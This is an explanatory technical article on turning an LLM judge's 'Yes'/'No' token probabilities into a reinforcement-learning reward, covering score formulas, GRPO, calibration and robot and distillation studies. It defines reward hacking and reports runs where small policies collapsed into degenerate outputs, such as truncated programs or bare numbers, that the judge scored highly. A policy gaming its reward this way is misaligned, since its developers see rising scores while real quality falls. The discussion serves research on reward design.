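# Using a judge's yes-or-no token probabilities as a training reward

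## What the reward is and why people use it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes a program can supply the score, such as by comparing the final number in a solution with an answer key. No such program exists for an essay, a refusal, or a math problem without an answer key, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. They can get a grade with little compute by asking the second model a yes-or-no question and taking the probability it gives to "Yes".

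### One query to a judge

*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses a very simple version of this reward. A small model writes a solution to a grade-school word problem. A larger model then receives a prompt that gives it the role of a math teacher and contains the question, the solution, and the words "Is the response correct? Answer Yes or No only." The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the larger model does not have to write anything after it.

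At that point the larger model has already computed a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It exponentiates each logit $z$ and divides by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Ordinarily the model would draw its next token from this distribution. Here the training code just looks up the entries for "Yes" and "No". Suppose their logits are 21 and 19. The difference, 2, is the log-odds, and the probability of "Yes" over those two tokens alone is

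$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}})}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

The probability of "Yes" is lower when measured over the whole vocabulary, because some probability goes to other tokens, such as a lower-case "yes". If "Yes" and "No" together hold 95% of the total, "Yes" has 0.84. Both numbers are yes-probabilities, so a description of the reward has to specify which one is used. Shen and colleagues use the two-token version, divide the log-odds by an adjustable temperature, and set the reward to zero below a threshold.

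The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the model that scores it. The judge is normally frozen, meaning its parameters do not change during the run. The judge instruction is the text that specifies what the judge should decide and how it should answer. Instead of having its token probabilities read, a judge can write out its answer. A written "Yes" that the code records as 1 is a sampled verdict, and a written "85%" is a verbalized probability. The difference matters when reading experiments because much of the evidence on how judges fail as rewards comes from sampled verdicts.

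A score of 0.88 is a proxy reward, not a measurement of correctness. Training uses it in place of the gold label, which is the best available measure of whether the output is good and is never shown to the policy. For a word problem, the gold label is a match with the answer key. For a safety question, it may be a human annotator's considered label. Reward hacking occurs when the policy finds kinds of bad output that the judge scores highly, so the proxy reward rises while the gold label stalls or falls. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, call reward hacking the standard worry about automated judges in training.

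### From a score to a change in the policy

In policy-gradient training, the policy samples an output $y$ for a prompt $x$, and the training code computes the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters makes $y$ more probable. The code then moves the parameters along this gradient in proportion to a weight based on the judge's score. A large positive weight makes the output much more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The code never differentiates through the judge, so the judge can be behind a commercial interface, provided the interface returns probabilities. The derivation assumes that the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters, as *REAL* (2026) points out, and a frozen, separate judge satisfies this assumption.

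The raw score makes a poor weight. If every score lies between 0 and 1, every sampled output gets a push upward, good or bad, and outputs to easy prompts get a bigger one than outputs to hard prompts. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), handles this by training an additional value model to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy answers the same prompt several times and the answers serve as one another's yardstick. With $G$ outputs and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

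$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

GRPO then weights every token in output $i$ by $A_i$. It also limits how far one update can move the policy's probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, while Shen and colleagues sampled seven or eight in their GRPO runs.

Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score, the advantages in a group sum to zero, one of the structural results in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). GRPO therefore makes the weakest outputs in a group less likely even when all of them are good. The subtraction also means that adding 0.2 to every score in a group changes nothing, so a judge's generosity does damage only when it favors a particular kind of answer, which then gains on the others.

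### Why a graded score is attractive

The most straightforward reason to use this reward is that it takes little computation. Reading a yes-probability takes one forward pass through the judge, with no text to generate or parse. Shen and colleagues timed several ways of scoring solutions to 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as judge, the yes-probability took 49 seconds, a generated score against a rubric took 152 seconds, and a generated score against a reference solution took 360 seconds. Commercial judges can also be cheap. Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents to rescore 4,324 items.

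The yes-probability was also no worse than the other scores at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems. Given one of each for the same question, the Qwen3 judge scored the correct one higher in 88.0% of pairs by yes-probability, 86.5% by the reference-based score, and 74.5% by the rubric. The test slightly favors the yes-probability because it counts ties as failures, and whole-number scores tie more often. On harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the reference-based score did better with the same judge, 97.4% against 91.0%, but it needs a known solution.

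The second reason people use this reward is that they don't have to train a reward model. In the conventional method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human comparisons between outputs, train a separate model on them, and use that model's scores as the reward. With a prompted judge, they can skip the first two steps. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* the judge is Jev, a commercial model that returns only the probability of a label. On harmful prompts, the reward is one minus the probability that the response meaningfully helps cause harm. With added terms for refusals and helpfulness on the other prompts, 300 training steps cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the HarmBench test from 0.287 to at most 0.033.

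Some uses need no reference answers either, so they can draw on many more questions. Shen and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter policy on about 385,000 questions without using their answers, with the yes-probability as the only reward, and it reached 33.1% on GSM8K. The same policy reached 30.5% when trained against the answer key on roughly 7,400 labeled problems. Those two runs differed in both the reward and the number of questions. In a third run, the policy trained on the larger set with somewhat noisy answers written by GPT-4 and did better than in either of the others, reaching 36.0%. The AIME experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it tested both rewards on the same 919 past problems. A 0.6-billion-parameter policy went from 9.2% on the 2024 exam to 10.7% with the answer key and 12.0% with the yes-probability. Adding some 14,000 unlabeled problems raised the yes-probability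 result to 15.5%. The exam has only 30 questions, which the researchers partly offset by averaging over 32 attempts at each. Some of their other runs on the yes-probability alone collapsed.

The remaining reason comes from the advantage formula. If every output in a group receives the same reward, every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Standard GRPO then sets the advantage to zero by convention (*ExTra*, 2026), so the prompt contributes nothing to learning from the reward. This happens often with 0-or-1 rewards. A policy that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces a uniform group with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is about 66% for $p = 0.9$ and four outputs. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four while training a model on GSM8K with a binary reward from the answer key. They found that 69% of the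 groups were uniform, and in most of those all four outputs were wrong.

Graded scores almost never tie. Suppose four outputs have yes-probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the code records only the more probable answer, all four score 1 and there is no training signal. The graded scores give advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This argument rests on arithmetic, and Nie and colleagues did not test a graded reward. They found two simpler fixes for binary rewards. Replacing the group mean with a fixed reference point raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of four, and doubling the group size with the usual advantage gave 81.7%. Because the advantage formula divides by the spread, graded scores of 0.904, 0.903, 0.902 and 0.901 would give the same four advantages as the scores above. Whether a gap of a thousandth reflects a difference in quality depends on the judge.

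### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers often call a graded reward "dense", which causes confusion. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), from Meta, uses the word for a continuous score given to a whole output, in contrast to the sparse pass-or-fail signal from a checking program. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses it for an edit distance between an output and its target, but notes that this doesn't give a reward for each token.

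Other authors measure density by how many rewards an output receives. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "reward density" for the move from a single score at the end to separate signals for steps or segments, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes outcome-level, step-level and token-level rewards. A yes-probability for a finished answer is dense only in the sense that it is graded. Each output receives just one, so GRPO gives a faulty step in the middle of a good solution the same advantage as the sound steps around it.

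A judge can also score partial outputs. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place a "+" or "−" after each reasoning step and read the probability that a language model gives to those marks, renormalized over the two. They use this probability to train a separate model that scores steps, and the policy's reward comes from that model rather than directly from the probability.

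### Where the idea came from

Researchers used token probabilities to measure a model's judgment before they used them as a training reward. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then judge their own answers. The prompt showed the question and a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the researchers calculated P(True) from the probabilities of the two options. They did this to test whether models can evaluate their own claims, and did not train a policy on the result. Answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated, meaning that it did not match the observed share of correct answers.

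*Constitutional AI* (2022) brought option probabilities into training by using them as targets for a preference model, which then supplied the reward. A feedback model received two responses, labeled (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing the less harmful one. Its normalized probabilities for the two options were the targets, and they worked much better than 0-or-1 labels. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually committed to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers ended up clamping them between 40% and 60%.

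In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) removed the intermediate reward model. Their "direct" variant asks an off-the-shelf model to rate an output from 1 to 10, computes the probability of each of the ten score tokens, takes the weighted average $\sum_i i\,P(i)$, and rescales it to run from −1 to 1 for use as the reward. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the supervised starting model 74% of the time. The figure was 68% for a policy that differed only in using a reward model trained on the same judge's labels, and raters preferred the direct variant to that policy 60% of the time. The researchers suspect that part of the gain comes from avoiding staleness, which occurs when a reward model trained on the early policy's outputs meets less and less familiar text as the policy changes. A frozen judge isn't trained on those early outputs, although unfamiliar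 text may still mislead it. Replacing the ten score tokens with "Yes" and "No" gives essentially the reward in the opening example.

### Rewards that use the policy's own probabilities

A similar-sounding family of rewards also uses token probabilities but has no judge. In *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes out its reasoning and an answer. The code then replaces that answer with a reference answer from the training data, runs the sequence through the policy again, and averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. The reward is high when the reasoning makes the reference answer likely. Averaging matters because a single token can greatly change a product of probabilities. For token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. The method also subtracts the score the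 reference answer gets without any reasoning.

A reward based on the policy's own probability of a reference answer does not require a second model, but unlike a yes-probability, it needs a reference answer for every question. It never evaluates the answer the policy actually wrote. It also changes as the policy changes, whereas a frozen judge gives the same output the same score throughout training. It has no judge instruction that could be badly worded or that the policy could exploit. Because of these differences, evidence about one kind of reward carries over poorly to the other.

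### The order of the decisions

Building a reward from yes-probabilities roughly starts with deciding which tokens count as "Yes" and whether the rest of the vocabulary stays in the denominator. The builder then checks the scores against labeled examples, to see whether outputs scored 0.8 are good about 80% of the time, and rewords the question to see how much the score changes for the same output. These checks should come before choosing a scale for training, such as probabilities or log-odds, and looking for bad outputs that the judge scores highly. During training, someone has to keep comparing the scores with gold labels on a sample. The last and least settled decision is whether to rewrite the judge instruction so that the judge's scores agree better with human labels. The rewritten instruction is itself fitted to a limited set of examples, and the policy will train against any errors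 in that fit.

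## Reading a score from the judge's logits

There are several ways to turn the judge's next-token probabilities into a reward, and papers often call different ones "the probability of Yes". The choice can change which of two outputs scores higher. It also determines whether the score depends only on how likely the judge is to answer "Yes" rather than "No", or also on how it tends to spell and format its answer.

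### Five scores from one distribution

Suppose the judge assigns probability 0.60 to "Yes", 0.081 to "No", and the remaining 0.319 to other tokens. The usual candidate scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Score | Formula | Value here | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-vocabulary probability | $P(\text{Yes})$ | 0.60 | 0 to 1 |
| Two-way probability | $\dfrac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$ | 0.88 | 0 to 1 |
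| Log-probability | $\log P(\text{Yes})$ | −0.51 | 0 or below |
| Log-odds | $\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})$ | 2.0 | any number |
| Sampled verdict | 1 if the judge generates "Yes", 0 if "No" | most likely 1 | 0 or 1 |

The log-odds are still the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. The logistic function turns the log-odds into the two-way probability. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) threshold the log-odds at zero to get a pass or fail on each grading criterion, and apply the logistic function to get a graded score.

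Because of this link, the two-way probability and the log-odds always rank outputs in the same order, as do $P(\text{Yes})$ and $\log P(\text{Yes})$. But the first pair can rank outputs differently from the second. For example, the judge might give another output 0.55 for "Yes", 0.01 for "No" and 0.44 for other tokens. This output has a lower $P(\text{Yes})$ than the one above, 0.55 against 0.60, but a higher two-way probability, 0.98 against 0.88. Training would favor a different output depending on which number is used as the reward.

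Two scores can rank outputs in the same order but space them differently. Going from a log-probability of −6 to −5 raises the probability only from 0.002 to 0.007. *ARS* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, notes that exponentiating a log-probability compresses differences at the low end, so a filter that ignores small changes may remove them. Spacing affects the size of training updates, but not the result of a test that uses only ranks.

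### Probability on other tokens

In the example, almost a third of the probability is on tokens other than "Yes" and "No". Before choosing a formula, it is worth printing the most probable tokens for a few dozen outputs to see what these other tokens are.

Often they are other spellings of the same answer. Many tokenizers treat "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space as three separate tokens, and the end of the prompt influences which one the judge prefers. The remedy is to add them up. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, define a set of tokens $V_{\text{YES}}$ for one verdict and $V_{\text{NO}}$ for the other, and compute

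$$\frac{\sum_{v\in V_{\text{YES}}} P(v)}{\sum_{v\in V_{\text{YES}}} P(v)+\sum_{v\in V_{\text{NO}}} P(v)}$$

Suppose variants of "Yes" account for 0.20 of the missing 0.319 and variants of "No" account for 0.09. The totals become 0.80 for "Yes" and 0.171 for "No", and the two-way probability falls from 0.88 to 0.82. The code has to add probabilities, since adding logits gives a meaningless result. It is also useful to check how the judge's answers continue, because a "No" that starts "No errors found" is approval.

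Sometimes the other tokens begin an explanation, such as "The" or "Let", or a hedge, such as "Partially". Summing variants of "Yes" and "No" doesn't help in that case. If "Yes" has probability 0.02 and "No" has 0.005, the two-way probability of "Yes" is 0.80, which looks confident but is computed from only 2.5% of the distribution. Fixing the prompt works better. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses a system prompt that tells the judge to return exactly one token, "Yes" or "No", without spaces, punctuation or explanation, and then normalizes over the two.

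Probability on tokens other than "Yes" and "No" matters more in training than in evaluation because the policy can change it. With a whole-vocabulary score, the policy can raise its reward by writing outputs that make the judge more likely to answer in the expected format, even if the odds of "Yes" against "No" stay the same. The two-way score removes that incentive, but it doesn't show when the judge stops answering the question. Logging the total probability of all "Yes" and "No" tokens alongside a two-way reward helps detect this and requires no extra judge calls.

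A judge can put nearly all its probability on yes and no even when the question has no clear answer. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges a fact-checking task with four permitted verdicts, including one for conflicting evidence. On 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting", four individual judges still chose "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of the time, although the prompt described the conflict label in detail and demonstrated it three times. These were generated verdicts, not token probabilities, but a yes-or-no prompt gives the judge even less room to express a conflict.

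Some commercial interfaces return only the 20 most probable tokens, a limit that Gulati and Wunder also discuss. If "No" is missing from the list, its probability is unknown, but it can't exceed that of the twentieth token. For example, if the twentieth token has probability 0.0001 and "Yes" has 0.60, the two-way probability of "Yes" is at least 0.9998. Recording this bound is safer than treating the missing probability as zero, which makes the log-odds infinite.

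### A probability or a sampled verdict

Let $q$ be the two-way probability, and suppose the judge samples its answer from "Yes" and "No" alone at temperature 1. The verdict $V$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is

$$E[V] = 1\cdot q + 0\cdot(1-q) = q$$

Reading $q$ directly therefore gives the same expected raw reward as sampling verdicts, without the sampling noise. At $q = 0.88$, a single verdict has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12} \approx 0.32$, and reducing that to 0.03 requires averaging about 100 verdicts. Reading the probability does not correct the judge's errors. If the judge gives 0.88 to a wrong solution, the reward is too high whether it is read directly or averaged over many verdicts.

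The equality depends on how the judge produces the verdict. If the judge samples from its whole vocabulary and the code scores everything except "Yes" as 0, the mean is 0.60 in the running example. If the judge uses greedy decoding, which always generates the most probable token, the verdict is 1 every time.

Group normalization can also break the equality. Take a group of two outputs with two-way probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. With these as rewards, GRPO gives the outputs advantages of +1 and −1, respectively. With sampled verdicts, the two outputs tie 74% of the time, and both advantages are zero. The better output wins 18% of the time and loses 8% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.10 instead of 1. The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, since subtracting the group mean alone would preserve the equality. With GRPO, switching from verdicts to probabilities therefore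 reduces noise and, in this group, also makes the average push ten times stronger.

Several experiments have compared graded readings with verdicts on fixed sets of outputs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's distribution with its mode, the most probable answer. Four judges rated or ranked pairs of responses for which the human preference was known. For a yes-or-no question, the mean would be the two-way probability and the mode would be the greedy verdict, though these judges mostly gave scores from 1 to 9. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each response separately and without an explanation on RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, accuracy was 79.3% with the mean and 72.2% with the mode.

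Much of the difference came from ties. Llama's most probable score was the same for both responses in 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. So the probabilities of the less likely scores contain information about quality. The researchers did not train a policy on either the mean or the most probable score.

Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 models of four sizes judge whether a response met a criterion, and compared the models' generated yes-or-no verdicts with their log-odds. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels. On the general-purpose benchmark, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge had an accuracy of 0.518 with generated verdicts and 0.766 with log-odds. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter judge, at 0.888 with generated verdicts and 0.907 with log-odds. The researchers converted the log-odds to yes or no by cutting them at zero, so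 the gain cannot come from the finer detail in a continuous score. A likelier cause is formatting, because they counted generated answers as invalid when the code could not parse them. After they fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model to write verdicts, its accuracy was 0.902 with generated verdicts and 0.713 with log-odds.

The logits also leave out some of what the judge has computed. In the same study, a linear classifier trained on the judge's internal activations beat both readings at every size before fine-tuning, reaching 0.875 with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Gulati and Wunder found something similar when models judged their own math solutions. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, a classifier on activations caught between 1 and 23 percentage points more of the errors than the two-way probability did, across six combinations of model and dataset. Such a classifier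 needs labeled examples, though, and theirs ranked answers less well when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. Xie and colleagues used a classifier of this kind as the training reward instead of the log-odds.

A score that can take any value may in practice take only a few. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reward models for generated video, one of which used the score of the "yes" token. When trained to judge whether a video matched its prompt, this model gave many videos nearly identical scores, and its accuracy on videos from unfamiliar generators was 31%. A model with an ordinary numerical output layer had the same problem, so the "yes" token was not the cause. A frozen judge may behave differently from these trained models, but a histogram of scores is a quick way to check either for this clustering.

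### When the judge reasons first

Many judges write out their reasoning before answering, and some models can't avoid it. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that, with a limit of ten generated tokens, judges that always reason used all ten on reasoning and never reached a verdict. The first token from these models is part of the reasoning, so the code has to let the reasoning finish and read the probabilities at the verdict.

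The number found there has a different meaning. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the policy's output and $c$ for the judge's reasoning trace. The judge's overall probability of "Yes" is an average over all the traces it might have written:

$$P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y)=\sum_c P(c\mid x,y)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c)$$

After one trace $c$, the code can read only the last factor, $P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c)$. By then the judge has usually written its conclusion, and the probability of the matching token is close to 1. Suppose the judge concludes that a solution is correct in 70% of traces and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 in those, but 0.01 in the other 30%. The overall probability of "Yes" is about 0.70, but the reading from any single trace is far from that value.

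To recover a graded score, the code has to sample several traces and average the readings. With eight traces in this example, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.16. When every reading is almost 0 or 1, averaging probabilities is hardly better than counting verdicts. Sampling eight traces also requires generating eight written explanations instead of running one forward pass.

Wang and colleagues measured this sharpening on RewardBench. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the judge's distribution for single responses. GPT-4o's averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The loss of spread hurt the smaller judges most. With the mean of the distribution as the score, writing an explanation first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7%, and GPT-4o's only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

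Judges may still benefit from reasoning. In their experiments, the smaller judges did much worse without an explanation when they had to name the better of two responses directly. Prometheus-2-7B, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, another set of human preferences. The explanations in these tests were also brief, and the judges were not trained to reason at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested the newer Qwen3-4B with and without its thinking mode and found that thinking made it more robust to every bias tested, including a preference for whichever response comes first. A builder may thus have to choose between better judgments with reasoning and more finely graded scores without it.

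A compromise is to sample one trace and then take the mean of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. *REAL* describes this method, known as the RAIL predictor, for judges that give a digit from 0 to 9. The mean is preferred because, under squared error, the best prediction is the expected gold score given the input and the trace. The judge's mean equals that expectation only if its probabilities are accurate. The mean also depends on the one sampled trace, so another sample may give a very different score.

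### TOPReward: log-probabilities for robot videos

The clearest use of a raw log-probability comes from robotics. A robot that is learning to fold a towel needs feedback before the towel is folded, and hand-written measures of progress are laborious. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, take the feedback from a frozen vision-language model. They show it a video of the robot, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing a given task. The prompt continues with "Decide whether the above statement is True or not" and ends by presenting "True" as the answer. The reward at time $t$ is the log-probability of that last token, given the video up to $t$:

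$$r_t = \log p(\text{True}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

To get a progress curve, the researchers pick evenly spaced points in the video and run the model once on each prefix (the video up to that point), without generating anything. As the robot gets closer to finishing, the statement becomes more plausible and the log-probability tends to rise. Scoring every prefix makes the reward dense over time as well as graded.

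They compared the method with Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which the model sees shuffled frames and writes a progress estimate for each. The main measure was the rank correlation between the scores and the true frame order, where 1 is a perfect match. On 497 successful episodes from ManiRewardBench, their collection of real robot tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.942 with log-probabilities and 0.316 with written estimates. The model therefore contained far more information about progress than its written estimates showed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with written estimates on another collection, reaching 0.572 compared with 0.430 for log-probabilities. The researchers attribute this partly to the chat formatting that its interface imposes.

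A score that rose only with the length of the video would also get a perfect rank correlation on successful episodes. Chen and colleagues therefore paired 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The mean log-probability of "True" dropped from −1.68 to −5.04 (probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006), so the score does depend on the instruction. Even with the right instruction, "True" typically received a small share of the probability, and its log-probability alone can't show whether the rest was on "False" or on unrelated tokens. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) puts TOPReward among the methods that use a frozen model's general knowledge and advises against reading such scores as calibrated progress.

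The researchers also tested whether the method can tell successful attempts from failures, using 150 successes and 129 failures. They report an area under the ROC curve of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with the 32-billion-parameter version, against 0.930 for Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data. This area is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. The test scored each video by the sum of two quantities, each standardized across the test videos, rather than by $r_t$. One is how much the log-odds of "True" against "False" rise from the first three prefixes to the last three. The other is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" when the model sees the full video and a direct question. Unlike $r_t$, both quantities use the negative answer.

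For policy learning, the team collected 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks on a small robot arm. Ordinary behavior cloning trains a policy to imitate every step of the demonstrations equally. The researchers instead weighted each step by the change in reward:

$$w_t = \min\{\exp(0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})),\ 2\}$$

Here $t-1$ stands for the previous sampled prefix. A rise of 1 in the log-probability gives a weight of 1.22, a fall of 1 gives 0.82, and no step can count more than double. With ten trials per task and partial credit for subtasks, the weighted policy beat ordinary cloning on all six:

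| Task | Ordinary cloning | Weighted cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Place toy car in box | 2 | 3 |
| Stack red cube on green cube | 1 | 2.33 |
| Put pen into cup | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Place doll in box | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up cube | 7 | 10 |
| Put cube in cup | 6 | 9 |

Ten trials is a small sample, and three of the six gains are between 0.66 and 1.33 successes. A more important limit for reinforcement learning is that the vision-language model scored only demonstrations people had recorded, never the policy's own attempts, so training could not reinforce odd behavior that happened to score well. The experiment shows that log-probabilities can pick out useful steps in existing data, but it does not test whether they remain reliable when a policy searches for high scores. *RoboStep* (2026) later used TOPReward as a comparison reward in online training with PPO, where this kind of search can happen.

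### Distillation from "Yes" and "No" logits

Shen and colleagues did let policies search against the score. They call their method distillation because a small student model learns from a larger one, though the student learns from the larger model's judgments and does not copy its text. With $\tau$ as the temperature and $a$ as the cutoff, the reward is

$$s = \begin{cases}\sigma(u) & \text{if } \sigma(u)\ge a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad u=\frac{\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})}{\tau}$$

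where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For grade-school problems they set $\tau = 1$ and $a = 0.35$, so the running example scores 0.88 and anything below 0.35 scores zero. For competition problems they set $\tau = 0.5$ and $a = 0.1$. The lower temperature doubles the log-odds, which raises the example to 0.98, and the cutoff then removes outputs with an ordinary two-way probability below 0.25.

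In the grade-school runs, the student wrote its solutions as short Python programs, and the judge read each program without running it and answered whether it solved the problem. To compare rewards on the same questions, the researchers also trained the 125-million-parameter student with the yes-probability on the GSM8K training problems alone. It scored 29.2% on the test set, close to the 30.5% scored by the student trained with the answer key. On SVAMP, a different set of word problems, it scored 37.0%, against 31.3% for the student trained with the answer key. So the yes-probability roughly matched the answer key on equal data, and its larger advantage in other runs came from the extra unlabeled questions it could score.

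Combining rewards helped more. With the large unlabeled question set, adding the answer-key reward on the labeled problems raised the student from 33.1% to 35.1% on GSM8K. Adding a correctness classifier to the yes-probability instead raised it to 40.7%. The researchers describe this second combination as unsupervised, but the classifier had already been trained on GSM8K solutions, so the combination still relied on task-specific training. The benefit was smaller for a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter student, which went from 69.1% with the answer key alone to 70.4% with both rewards.

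When the yes-probability was the only reward, some runs collapsed, and the student produced degenerate answers that the judge scored much higher than sensible programs with a mistake. In one example, the student stopped writing code after the function's opening lines, which contain the problem text. In other cases, it returned a number without any reasoning. Training went from normal to failing quickly. On SVAMP, a 350-million-parameter student trained with only this reward collapsed, while the 125-million-parameter student reached 44.5%.

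Before training, the researchers tested the judge, and on SVAMP it scored the correct solution above the incorrect one in 93% of pairs. But those pairs came from the student at the start of training, when it was still writing programs, so the test gave little information about how the judge would score empty ones. The cutoff did not help either, since it only removes low scores. In one setting, the team told the student to write out its full reasoning and gave zero judge reward to programs shorter than four lines. This made otherwise stable runs worse, and it sometimes left every output with a score of zero, which also caused a collapse. Mixing in answer-key rewards on labeled problems worked better and kept training stable.

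### Grad2Reward: dividing a verdict among tokens

All the scores so far give one number to an output or to a prefix of it. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) uses the judge to decide which tokens in a response deserve credit. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The method first computes a reward from ordinary sampled verdicts. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge generates "True" or "False", and the response earns the criterion's weight if the answer is "True".

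The method then measures how sensitive the verdict is to each token of the response. Inside the judge, every token is represented by a vector $e_t$, its embedding. For the verdict $z$, the code calculates

$$b_t = e_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\log p(z)$$

Moving the embedding a small step along the gradient would make the verdict more probable. The product of the gradient and the embedding estimates how much the log-probability would drop if the embedding were set to zero, assuming the effect is linear. A softmax over the $b_t$ turns them into positive shares that sum to one, and each token receives its share of the verdict's reward.

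The resulting reward is dense in that every token gets its own number, but the total for each criterion is still all or nothing, so a response that barely earned a "True" has as much reward to distribute among its tokens as one that earned it easily. The experiments distributed verdicts, but the code already has the judge's probabilities and could distribute the two-way probability instead. The method also needs gradients from inside the judge, which rules out commercial models that return only probabilities.

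On HealthBench, which grades medical answers against rubrics, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after training with the undivided verdict as its reward, and 44.5 with the divided verdict. Larger models, separate from the training judge, graded the answers, so the gain was not just a better fit to that judge, though no human labels confirmed it. Training with the divided verdict also matched the undivided verdict's performance in a little over half as many steps.

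The evidence for the particular formula is weaker than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler versions that based each token's share only on the size of the gradient. These scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench, and the paper describes both as improvements over the undivided verdict. But the 32.2 it lists for the undivided verdict is the untrained policy's score in the main results. Compared with the undivided verdict's score of 39.5, the simpler versions did slightly worse on HealthBench, and on the other three benchmarks they did better on two and worse on one. Dividing a verdict among tokens therefore seems to help only when the division is good.

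## Checking whether the probabilities are calibrated

If a judge is calibrated, about 88% of the outputs it gives a yes-probability near 0.88 are good. The softmax doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to check by labeling a sample of outputs and counting how many of those scored near 0.88 are good. This check can measure the wrong probability, and a judge can pass it but still be useless in training.

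### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The two-way probability of "Yes", $q$, can be read as a score for the output, while the confidence in the judge's verdict is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. For example, a $q$ of 0.05 would mean a 5% chance that the output is good and a 95% chance that the verdict "No" is right.

A reward uses $q$, but many studies of judges measure confidence in the verdict instead, to decide which verdicts to send to a human reviewer. If $q$ is calibrated, the confidence is too, but the reverse isn't always true. For example, a judge might score 100 outputs at 0.9, of which 80 are good, and another 100 at 0.1, of which none are good. Its verdict is "Yes" for the first group and "No" for the second, both with a confidence of 0.9. The verdicts are right 180 times out of 200, so the confidence is calibrated, but every score is 0.1 too high.

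### Reliability curves, ECE and the Brier score

The usual check sorts labeled outputs into bins by score. A reliability curve plots the share of good outputs in each bin against the bin's mean score. A calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal, and a judge that scores too generously has a curve below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share good}_m-\text{mean score}_m\bigr|$$

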